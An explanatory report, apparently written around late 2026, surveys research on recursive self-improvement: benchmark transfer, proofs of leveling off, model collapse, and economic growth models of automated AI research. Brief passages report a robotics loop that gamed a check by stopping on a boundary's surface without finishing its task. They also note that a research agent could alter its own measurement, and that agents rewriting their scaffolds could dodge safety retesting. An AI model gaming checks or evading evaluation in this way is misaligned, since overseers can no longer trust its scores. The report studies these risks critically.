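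Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", because the model, the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents were all fixed.

### What published claims measure

To find out how often researchers run the right test, Chen, Zhu and Zheng collected preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173, 106 of them posted since the beginning of September. Of the 173, 114 were studies that ran an improvement loop and evaluated it, and 90 of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

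| Evidence in the 90 studies | Share |
|---|---|
| Tested the system beyond the tasks used to develop it | 90% |
| Tested it on tasks that played no part in choosing a version | 60% |
| Compared the loop with another use of the same budget | 37% |
| Ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results | 22% |

These figures may be too generous. An AI assistant did much of the first classification. It disagreed with a human coder in 177 cases, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of them. In the sample that people checked, only 45% of the studies included tasks that were not used for selection, and 14% tested repeated runs.

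Repeated runs matter because chance can produce apparent progress. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes that have no effect and keeps every one that beats the best score so far. If the scores vary at random, the loop will accept about four changes on average, and its best score will rise each time. Testing on new tasks exposes this false gain, and repeated runs show whether a real gain depended on one lucky sequence of changes.

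Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four ran a swap test with equal budgets. STOP's result was mixed. The clearest success was MetaRSI, in which the updated improver added 7.2 points to a system and the original added 4.9 to an identical copy. Sivia also passed. MASS reported gains when AI judges did the grading, but scores on two benchmarks with automatic tests stayed flat.

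Three more studies ran improvers from the same starting point, and the later versions did better in all three, though none stated that the budgets were equal. One of them compared improvers from five successive rounds. But AIDE² found no clear difference between an agent that its loop had discovered and one that people had designed. It ran each agent three times, and the final scores were 0.780 and 0.782.

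A better improver is therefore possible, and a few studies have probably produced one, though far more claim to have done so than have shown it. Showing that improvement compounds would require a series of swap tests in which the advantage grew from one generation to the next. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not measure how many studies had attempted this.

They also collected cases in which a loop's own scores were misleading. A robotics system accepted only changes that passed several checks, yet in 123 rounds the robot never completed its main task. One check used a spherical boundary around the target, and the system learned to stop exactly on the boundary's surface. People had to repair the scaffold about twice for each new skill the system accepted. In a milder case, the Mendel Gödel Machine, another descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 problems it practiced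 on. On two sets of new problems, the same changes raised its score by only 10.0 and 13.3 points.

Their search missed work that doesn't use the phrase, including most of the established systems. But they found the same pattern when they separately examined 20 well-known studies, and only STOP included a swap test with equal budgets.

### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three methods: ACE, Hyperagents and AHE, which revises an agent's prompts, tools and code. Each agent played one of six computer games and revised itself after every task. The researchers then tested it in steps, each further from what it had practiced. With three methods and six games, most steps had 18 cases.

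| What the agent faced | Cases with a higher score |
|---|---|
| Tasks it had already played | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks in the same game | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game that needs similar skills | 9 of 18 |
| A different game that needs other skills (Hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

The agents usually improved at the game they practiced. On new tasks in a combat game, Hyperagents' score rose from 0.597 to 1.433, and on harder ones from 0.233 to 1.314. When tested on a different game, the agents improved only about half the time. Transfer could also work in only one direction. All three methods got better at a minesweeping game by practicing one called Hero, but got slightly worse at Hero by practicing minesweeping. Some of the changes were small, and two of the games had only five test tasks each, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that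 agents improved less often on games they hadn't practiced.

The agents sometimes did worse on tasks they had already played, which suggests that later edits undid earlier ones. A system that loses gains this way has to redo some of its work.

Xu and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the changes that each method kept. Researchers had built Hyperagents so that it could rewrite its own improver, but none of the 345 changes it kept in this setting did so. They all concerned the task agent's prompts, memory or code.

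When Xu and colleagues adapted the method to an existing agent program and explicitly allowed changes to the improver, such changes made up 20% to 45% of those the system kept. In the combat game, the original program scored 0.751. The score rose to 1.207 with a fixed improver and 1.326 with one that could change, so the fixed improver achieved about four fifths of the gain. The comparison covers one game and isn't a swap test, but it suggests that most of the progress was ordinary improvement at the task.

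### Whether a longer memory helped

If long context is to drive self-improvement, a system that keeps more of its history should improve more. The experiments offer only indirect evidence.

Record-keeping was useful in several systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote itself better tools for managing a long context, and the memory that Hyperagents developed was one of the features that carried over to new subjects. The Darwin Gödel Machine also did better with its archive than when it always built on its latest version. But the archive is a set of old programs on disk, and each new agent comes from only one of them. Its success shows that it helps to be able to go back and try another branch, which is different from having the whole history in the context window.

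*Agentic Context Engineering* comes closest to measuring the effect of longer notes. Compared with having no notes, the agent scored 3.0 points higher with a playbook of 18,282 tokens and 6.6 points lower with one of 122 tokens. The two playbooks also differed in content, so bad advice in the short one may have caused the drop. In SwarmRSI, a system did better on new tasks when it inherited its earlier research record than when it started with an empty one, at equal cost. This benefit is also hard to interpret, because the record contained parts of the solutions.

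Systems with access to their own history sometimes still repeated themselves. The Hyperagents design lets the improver consult all earlier versions and their results, but in the game Hero, 67.6% of the changes it proposed duplicated other proposals. In Stroganov's study, Grok-4's three improvement runs ended after 18 or 19 versions because they reached a context limit. By then the model was adding only a word or two at a time, so a longer window would probably have allowed more edits of that size.

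None of these experiments was designed to vary the length of the context while holding everything else fixed. *LOCA-bench* (2026) controls how much an agent's context grows and compares ways of managing that growth, such as deleting old material or saving it to memory files, but its agents don't modify themselves. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that does modify itself, and argues that the quality of the context matters more than its length. On this view, even a system with an unlimited window would have to choose between including everything relevant and keeping the text short enough to use well. That is plausible given how models handle long inputs, but it is an argument about design, not a measurement of what a longer window would add.

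A direct test would run the same self-modifying agent with two window sizes, such as 100,000 and one million tokens, on the same tasks and budget, and then put the two resulting improvers through a swap test. Each step costs more with a full window, so the agent with the larger window would get fewer attempts and would have to learn more from each one to compensate.

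## When self-revision with an unchanged model must level off

In most of those experiments, the system rewrote its notes or code while the underlying language model stayed the same. The runs were too short to show what would happen if such a system kept revising itself indefinitely. Several researchers have tried to answer that mathematically, and they seem to disagree, in large part because they measure different things. Rintaro Ando claims unbounded growth beyond a certain threshold, while others argue that the gains must fade. None of the three papers with these arguments appears to have passed peer review, but the main proofs are short enough to check by hand.

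### Ando's claim of unbounded growth

In 2025 Ando proposed a "noise-to-meaning" model of a system that feeds its output back into its own context. Each round has two steps:

output = Ψ(random draw, context)

new context = U(context, output)

Ψ stands for the language model, which reads the context and writes new text. The random draw reflects how language models normally choose each word partly by chance. U is the rule for updating the context, such as adding the model's output to the end.

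Suppose different random draws always lead to different outputs, and each output replaces some fixed part of the context. One of Ando's theorems shows that the context then can't stay the same from one round to the next unless the randomness disappears. But the context can keep changing without improving. In Stroganov's experiment, GPT-4o's prompt never settled either, and the model couldn't reliably tell the new versions from the old ones.

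The growth theorem adds a threshold, Γ. Ando assumes that once the context is larger than Γ, every output contains more than Γ units of information, and that the context then grows by at least δ times that amount, where δ is a positive constant. After k more rounds:

size of context ≥ size when it passed the threshold + k × δ × Γ

The right-hand side grows without limit, so the context does too. But this conclusion adds little to the assumptions, because anything that grows by at least a fixed amount every round will eventually pass any size. The guaranteed growth is also only linear, so each doubling can take longer than the one before.

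Ando says the system's internal complexity grows, but in the theorem only the size of the context grows. One suggested measure of information is the number of bits saved by compressing a text. A million copies of the same sentence would score very high on this measure, but the system would learn nothing from them. Ando also states that compression shortens every text by at least one bit. No reversible method can do this, because there are fewer short texts than long ones.

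Ando's experiment also measured length. A small Llama model ran on a laptop, with its output fed back to it for ten rounds. With some randomness in word choice, the context grew by about 22 tokens a round and reached 218 tokens. Without randomness, it settled at nine tokens. Neither result shows whether the model got better at anything.

Ando acknowledges that a finite window rules out unlimited growth, so the theorem applies only to a hypothetical infinite window. At 22 tokens a round, a window of one million tokens would fill after about 45,000 rounds. The system could move older text into files, but a larger archive helps only if the model can use it to do something new.

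Ando also suggests removing the randomness as a "kill-switch". This stops the growth in the model because every round then produces the same output. But a real agent would still read new test results each round and could act on them, so removing the randomness would be a poor safeguard.

### Why gains on a bounded score shrink to zero

The result is very different for a measure of quality. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, consider a score with a maximum, such as the percentage of tests a program passes. If no round lowers the score, the proof takes three lines:

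1. After T rounds, the score is the starting score plus all the gains: V(T) = V(0) + g(1) + … + g(T).
2. The score can't exceed 100, so the gains can't add up to more than 100 − V(0), however many rounds there are.
3. If gains of some fixed size kept recurring, their sum would eventually pass that limit, so the gains must shrink toward zero.

A system that starts at 40 has 60 points left to gain, so at most 12 rounds can each add five points or more. The proof does not establish when those rounds will come. Successive gains of 5, 10 and 20 points would fit within the limit, so the system could speed up for a while before leveling off.

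### How a new scaffold can restart progress

A system may stall well below the maximum because its tools are too limited. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that a better scaffold can raise this limit without changing the weights. Their example is an agent working with a test that sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code, so the agent can't tell whether its repairs work. The agent writes a small script that isolates the problem and keeps the script, so in later rounds it can check repairs that it couldn't check before.

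They also assume that the weights set a ceiling on the score the model could reach with any scaffold it can build. They compare the model to a craftsman whose tools extend what his hands can do but don't make his hands more skillful.

Suppose a coding agent starts at 20 points out of 100, and each round closes half the gap between its score and its current limit. With the original scaffold, the limit is 60. After round 3, the agent builds a testing tool that raises the limit to 80. After round 6, it builds a search tool that raises the limit to 90, the highest its weights allow.

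| Round | Current limit | Gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 60 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 60 | 5.0 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 80 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 80 | 6.3 | 73.8 |
| 6 | 80 | 3.1 | 76.9 |
| 7 | 90 | 6.6 | 83.4 |
| 8 | 90 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| 9 | 90 | 1.6 | 88.4 |

Someone who saw only the first three rounds would think the agent had nearly finished improving, while someone who saw only rounds 3 and 4 might think its improvement was accelerating. After round 6, the agent can gain at most another 13.1 points, however many rounds it runs. To pass 90, it needs different weights, either from methods such as test-time training or a new model.

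AI companies mostly decide when to repeat their safety tests based on what has happened in training, so an agent that rewrites its own tools between tests could gain abilities without triggering a new test. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore want auditors to track changes to the agent's scaffold as well.

Some evidence suggests that the model limits what a scaffold can do. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Hui Xue and Fan Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process. With a strong model, that process beat procedures designed by people, but with a medium one it did worse. STOP also needed a strong enough model. These results are consistent with a ceiling that depends on the weights, but they don't show how high it is.

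### Whether more agents raise the ceiling

Schmidt's scenario of a million AI researchers relies on having many researchers rather than better weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best of several agents' answers can't exceed the best agent's ceiling, although it may reach that ceiling sooner.

But the proof is about the quality of the single best answer, so the limit needn't apply to a varied set of tasks. Suppose one agent can repair only Python programs and another only Java programs. A system that tests both agents' repairs and keeps whichever works would solve more problems than either agent alone.

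Without a test to identify the right answer, the agents could take a vote, but this works only if they fail on different tasks. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tried it with 30 agents that all used Claude models, there were 23 tasks out of 55 on which more than half of the agents failed. In every round, there was at least one task that all 30 failed. Agents built on models from different companies might share fewer failures, but nobody has tested this with their method.

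### What the coding data show

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, four rounds to repair each fault in tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. They scored each task by the share of its tests that the best attempt so far had passed. After the first attempt, Sonnet's average score rose by 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 percentage points in successive rounds, and Haiku's by 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3. Most later rounds left the code unchanged, and at most 2.9% made it worse.

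The gains shrank, as the theorem predicts, but they would have shrunk anyway because the average included already solved tasks, which could add nothing more, and the remaining tasks were harder. The software also stopped working on a task once it passed, so there is no record of what further rounds would have done. Four rounds are also too few to locate a ceiling.

The researchers also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at OnCorps, the software company where they work. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the number of lines changed fell as the session went on. They estimated that each change was about 77% as large as the one before.

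However, the same pattern appears in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, with each change about 86% as large as the one before. People also tend to make the big changes first and then polish them, so the decline doesn't show that the AI had reached the limit of what its weights allowed. The number of lines changed is a poor guide to quality too, since a one-line repair can be the most valuable change of the day.

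Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a more informative experiment, which they did not run. It would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one in which the agent can write new tools and keep them. Every agent would work on the same tasks for every round, even after a success. If the argument is right, scaffolds with more useful tools should level off at higher scores, and only the agent that writes its own tools should be able to raise its limit during a run. If all four solved the same tasks, the new tools wouldn't have extended what the model could do.

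### How much the ceiling rules out

A score with a maximum rules out runaway improvement by definition, because a system at 60% can't double its score. But small gains near the maximum can greatly increase the length of the tasks a system can complete. If a single mistake ruins a task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has about an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% the figure is 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. The first gain is 0.9 percentage points and the second is only 0.09, but each makes the task the agent can complete at even odds about ten times longer.

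So the same progress can level off on one measure and grow exponentially on another. If each tenfold increase in job length also took less time than the last, job length would grow at a runaway pace while the score approached 100%. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends on quality having a fixed maximum, which may not be true of an open-ended goal.

The ceiling set by the weights is also an assumption. Nobody has measured it for any model, and it may be very high. Human brains have evolved little over thousands of years, yet people with better tools, writing and institutions went from stone axes to computer chips. This comparison is generous to models, because a person's brain changes with learning and frozen weights don't. Still, if the weights limit a model as loosely as biology has limited human culture, a fixed model could become dangerous long before it leveled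 off.

### What happens when models train on their own output

A system that trains on its own writing no longer has fixed weights, so this ceiling doesn't apply. But Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that such training has no built-in tendency to make the system better. Suppose a successor learns to predict its predecessor's text, with unlimited text to learn from. Its average error is:

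error = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

Q is the set of probabilities the predecessor gives to every possible text, and R is the successor's set. H(Q) depends on how varied the predecessor's text is, so the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q and is zero only when they are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the predecessor.

A model that learns from a limited amount of its predecessor's text is usually a worse copy of it. Suppose a model ends one article in 1,000 with a joke, and its successor learns how often to do so from a sample of 1,000 articles. There is a 37% chance that no article in the sample ends with a joke, in which case no later generation will end one that way. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ. In their simple model, a generation that learns from N samples loses on average 1/N of the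 remaining diversity. With 100 samples per generation, half the diversity is gone, on average, after 69 generations.

Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse, and Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it with real models in *Nature* in 2024. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites later work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny share of model-generated text could stop larger training sets from producing better models. But Zenil and colleagues point out that replacing the original data with generated text can cause collapse, while adding generated text to the original data can prevent it.

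The outside evidence can even shrink to a negligible share of the data. In another simple model from the same paper, each new generation is a mixture of the real world and the previous generation:

new model = α × real world + (1 − α) × old model

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α, where α is the outside share. If α falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the original error is left after 99 rounds, when the outside share is 1%. If α falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never drops below half its original size. The error approaches zero if and only if the sum of the outside shares over all rounds grows without limit. This calculation ignores sampling error, so in practice each generation would also need enough data.

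A related limit applies to a fixed model that rereads its own notes. By the data-processing inequality, thinking about evidence cannot produce more information about the world than the evidence and the model's existing knowledge already contain. But the model may not yet have worked out everything that information implies. A computer may need years to find the factors of a large number, for instance, even though the number itself determines them. Similarly, the hypothetical research agent could learn a lot by rereading its 2,000 experiments, but it would have to run another one to learn anything beyond what they contain.

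### Which loops have an outside check

Zenil and colleagues think something other than the model's own assessment must be able to show that the model is wrong, but they don't think this requires human involvement. Several of the systems described so far meet this condition.

| Loop | What decides whether a change is better | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program that plays itself | The rules and the result of the game | Yes |
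| A system that writes mathematical proofs | A proof checker | Yes |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine | Tests of software repairs | Yes |
| SEAL | Questions with known answers | Yes |
| The research agent | Measured training speed | Yes, unless it can alter the measurement |
| Stroganov's self-written prompts | The same model's judgement | No |
| A model trained only to copy its own output | Nothing | No |

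Self-revision without an outside check has worked poorly in past experiments. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review 2023 experiments with Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers. It stopped improving them after a few rounds. Jie Huang and colleagues found that models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse. Newer models may be better at finding their own mistakes, but MASS showed gains only when AI judges did the grading.

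According to the subtitle of Zenil and colleagues' paper, self-improvement and the singularity "are not near" without "symbolic model synthesis". By this they mean building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing them. A neural network that does this also counts, and they accept that Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra already do some of it. Their argument is therefore strong when applied to a model that only copies itself, but much weaker when applied to automated AI research, where agents write programs, run them and measure the results.

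They see a harder problem in a system that has to improve its own tests. The result of a chess game is a good measure however strong the players become, but a system that keeps getting better at science will eventually need to decide what to measure. If the same model proposes the changes and designs the tests, a rising score may only mean that the changes match the model's own judgments more often.

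Even a reliable checker covers only part of the problem. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wrote their paper with a lot of help from AI and used Lean, a proof checker, to catch errors in the algebra. Lean turned up a counterexample to their conjecture that picking the best of several answers could beat the best agent's ceiling, but it couldn't show whether real agents have such a ceiling.

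## When automated AI research would keep accelerating

A system that builds its successor can get past the limits set by its own weights, because the successor has new ones. Recursive improvement could still slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last (premise 4), or if the process runs short of chips, time or human judgement (premise 5). To study premise 4, researchers have used an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe growth driven by research.

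### The growth equation

dA/dt = θ × A^(1 − β) × R^λ

A is software efficiency, the useful work that software does with a given amount of computing, and dA/dt is the speed at which A improves. R is research effort, and θ is a constant.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 62% faster, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, the same effort always adds the same amount to A, so raising A from 200 to 300 takes as long as raising it from 100 to 200, although the gain is 50% instead of 100%.

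While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases with β = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

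| λ | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Months for the first five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4, 27.6 |

The first five doublings take just under four years in the first case and almost eight in the second. Mathematically, the first case reaches infinity after seven years and nine months.

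A λ of 1.2 keeps the arithmetic simple, but economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. A higher value would mean that each researcher gets more done when there are more researchers. The loop can also accelerate with a lower λ if β is lower still. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give the same r of 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. The loop accelerates whenever r is above 1, and how sharply it does so depends on the difference between λ and β.

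A loop that slows down can still be fast for a while. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose that software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research, and that r is 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within ten months. (Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, instead of 23%, because they assume that researchers never duplicate work, so λ = 1.) With an r of 3, the doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

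### What a longer memory would change

The equation does not include context windows, but a longer usable context could make each AI researcher better at research. The effects described below are inferred from the model, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose that remembering years of experiments makes every AI researcher twice as productive. In the case with λ = 0.7, progress immediately becomes 62% faster, and the first doubling takes 7.4 months instead of 12. But λ and β stay the same, so each doubling still takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The next three take 9.1, 11.2 and 13.8 months, so by the fourth doubling, progress is slower than it was at the start without the better memory.

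This is a one-off gain that raises the level of progress but leaves r unchanged. If r is already above 1, it makes every later doubling come sooner, which could matter a great deal to anyone trying to prepare, but the loop would have accelerated without it.

If every doubling of software efficiency also improved each AI researcher's memory or its use of that memory, research effort would grow faster than the number of copies. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, each doubling would have to make every researcher at least 35% more productive for the loop to accelerate. Longer context windows might provide this for a few doublings, but they also use more chip memory per copy. The same chips would therefore run fewer copies, and the gain in each copy's productivity would have to outweigh that loss.

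Long context could also change the exponents. Thousands of agents that could read one another's records might duplicate fewer experiments, which would raise λ. An agent that understood why thirty earlier ideas had failed might keep finding good ones for longer, which would lower β. Small changes might not be enough to sustain acceleration, though. If λ rose from 0.7 to 0.9 with β = 1, each doubling would still take 7% longer than the last.

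### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely on estimates by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, in data needed | 1.6 |
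| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. The range for r in that field is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data don't rule out a loop that fades. They also mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch that puts r for language models at least as high. The image recognition figure measures training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can use a trained system. Eth and Davidson note that the figures leave out new capabilities, which they think have mattered more than efficiency, so the true r could be higher.

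Counting only people may also make the estimate too high. AI researchers gained much more computing power over the same years, and some of the progress probably came from the extra experiments it allowed. With fixed hardware, progress would no longer get a boost from growing computing power.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count both research staff and computing for experiments as inputs. They assume that both inputs triple each year, and that software efficiency does too. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of the inputs gives an r of exactly 1, the borderline. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 if the inputs grew at the same rate as before.

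*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas which suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes runaway improvement less likely but doesn't rule it out, because ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, and the loop can still accelerate if λ is larger than β.

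All these estimates come from research that people did or directed, and AI agents may run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimized version.

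The agents found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' returns fell much faster than people's, and that progress had roughly stopped by the time spending reached the low thousands of dollars. They compare this to picking the apples within easy reach. The plotted curve comes from a single run, and the contest covers only one kind of optimization, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, a million agents would add far less than a value of r based on human researchers implies.

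### How strong the loop is now

Eth and Davidson's r describes a loop in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether today's loop, with people still in it, is strong enough to sustain acceleration. Their condition multiplies three effects:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. In past data, doubling software efficiency raised the score by about 4.5 points. With an r of 1, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort to keep growth from slowing, which is roughly 15% more research effort per point.

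To see whether AI was close to this threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop had a little over half the strength needed to reach the threshold.

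Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect the effect of each point to increase, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Naam is much more pessimistic, estimating that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually but doubts it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

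The productivity figure alone could account for the gap between the two estimates. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a total gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points, instead of 4 times, would leave the loop 5 to 10 times too weak. Gains that small are quite plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

| Source | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
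| Eth and Davidson | r once AI does all the research | 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 to 3.5 across five fields |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Strength of the current loop, where 1 is enough | About 0.56 |
| Naam | How much stronger the loop must become | 5 to 10 times |

The first two results can both be right. Eth and Davidson assume in their model that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, because people are no longer needed. In today's companies, people and chips still limit research effort, and doubling efficiency raises it by about 48% even on the generous fourfold figure. So the loop could be too weak to sustain itself now, but could accelerate after full automation.

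These calculations are also very sensitive to their inputs. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls from 15% per point to about 7%, and the 9% estimate already exceeds it. METR, where two of the paper's researchers work, calls the calibration "very loose".

Better measurements might not settle the question either. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that returns measured over a limited period can't prove or rule out an explosion, because they may change as A grows. He gives no estimate of r, which he defines as 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A when AI does all the research. This is above 1 exactly when λ/β is. He would treat a value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and also look at whether the value was rising.

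### When experiments need more chips

Premise 5 concerns everything the loop needs besides ideas. AI had helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, and METR found no sign of significant bottlenecks in the coming year in its November 2026 report on the company, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But METR wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

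Chips for experiments are the most obvious possible bottleneck. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

Whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop depends on how well thinking can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more careful thinking can make up for the shortage, for example by choosing only the most informative experiments. If σ is close to zero, thinking and experiments have to grow together, just as a car factory needs more engines as well as more wheels to make more cars.

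Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ with two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got opposite answers. In their baseline model, computing power and researchers could easily replace each other, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the loop. Their second model accounted for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the newest AI models, and the resulting estimate of σ was about zero.

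The second model makes a big difference because training runs for the newest AI models have used four to five times as much computing each year, while the world's total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of full-size experiments that all the world's chips could run falls by roughly a quarter a year. The data on computing and wages were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

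Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. This is a good answer if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed quality. It is weaker if each new idea has to be tried on the largest model the chips can train, because the number of such tests would stay the same even as the software became more efficient.

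Some ideas may also work only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T, the computing used for training, stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that training methods improved much faster at large scales than at small ones. But researchers may have made more progress at large scales because companies kept buying more chips and wanted ways to use them. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

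### The tasks left for people

Research also includes work that AI may not be able to do. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the rest allows. If people must still do a share h of the work, and AI does everything else s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose people must do 10% of the work, such as choosing research goals and deciding whether a result is useful. If AI does the remaining 90% a hundred times as fast, research as a whole becomes 9.2 times as fast. Making the AI a million times as fast raises that only to about 10, and running more copies of the AI after that adds almost nothing.

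The limit of 10 already includes the gain from people spending all their time on the tasks AI can't do, which Eth and Davidson point out is possible. A team that used to spend a tenth of its time on those tasks can do ten times as many by working only on them.

A better reply is that the human share of the work will shrink. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the limit on the speedup rises from 10 times to 20, and at 1% it is 100 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model in which better technology can increase the amount of AI research a chip can do and reduce the share of tasks only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments or training, so it covers only the replacement of human thinking.

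In the simple Amdahl case, only the second effect can keep the loop going once people are the bottleneck. If a 1% improvement in technology reduces the human share by μ%, the limit on research speed rises by about μ%. Growth then accelerates only if μ × r is above 1. With an r of 1.4, each 1% improvement would have to reduce the human share by more than about 0.7%. So the loop could accelerate before full automation, but it would slow down again if people still had to do a few tasks, such as judging what users want.

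Naam reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models could complete research tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability, which suggests that humans were still doing a large share of the research.

### Waiting for results

Even with enough chips and no tasks left for humans, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. Noam Brown objects that models that work for longer make research slower. Epoch AI quotes him telling the *Latent Space* podcast that it is easy to experiment on models that respond at once and "much harder when they take three hours to respond".

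Suppose a line of research takes twelve experiments, and researchers need the result of each one to design the next. The whole line takes about three months if each experiment lasts a week and a year if each lasts a month. A million extra researchers could start other lines of research, but they couldn't finish this one sooner.

The objection is especially strong for long-context systems, because testing them on the months-long projects they are meant for can take months. Epoch also points out that training on long tasks provides little feedback, because the system may work for months before it becomes clear whether its research strategy was good.

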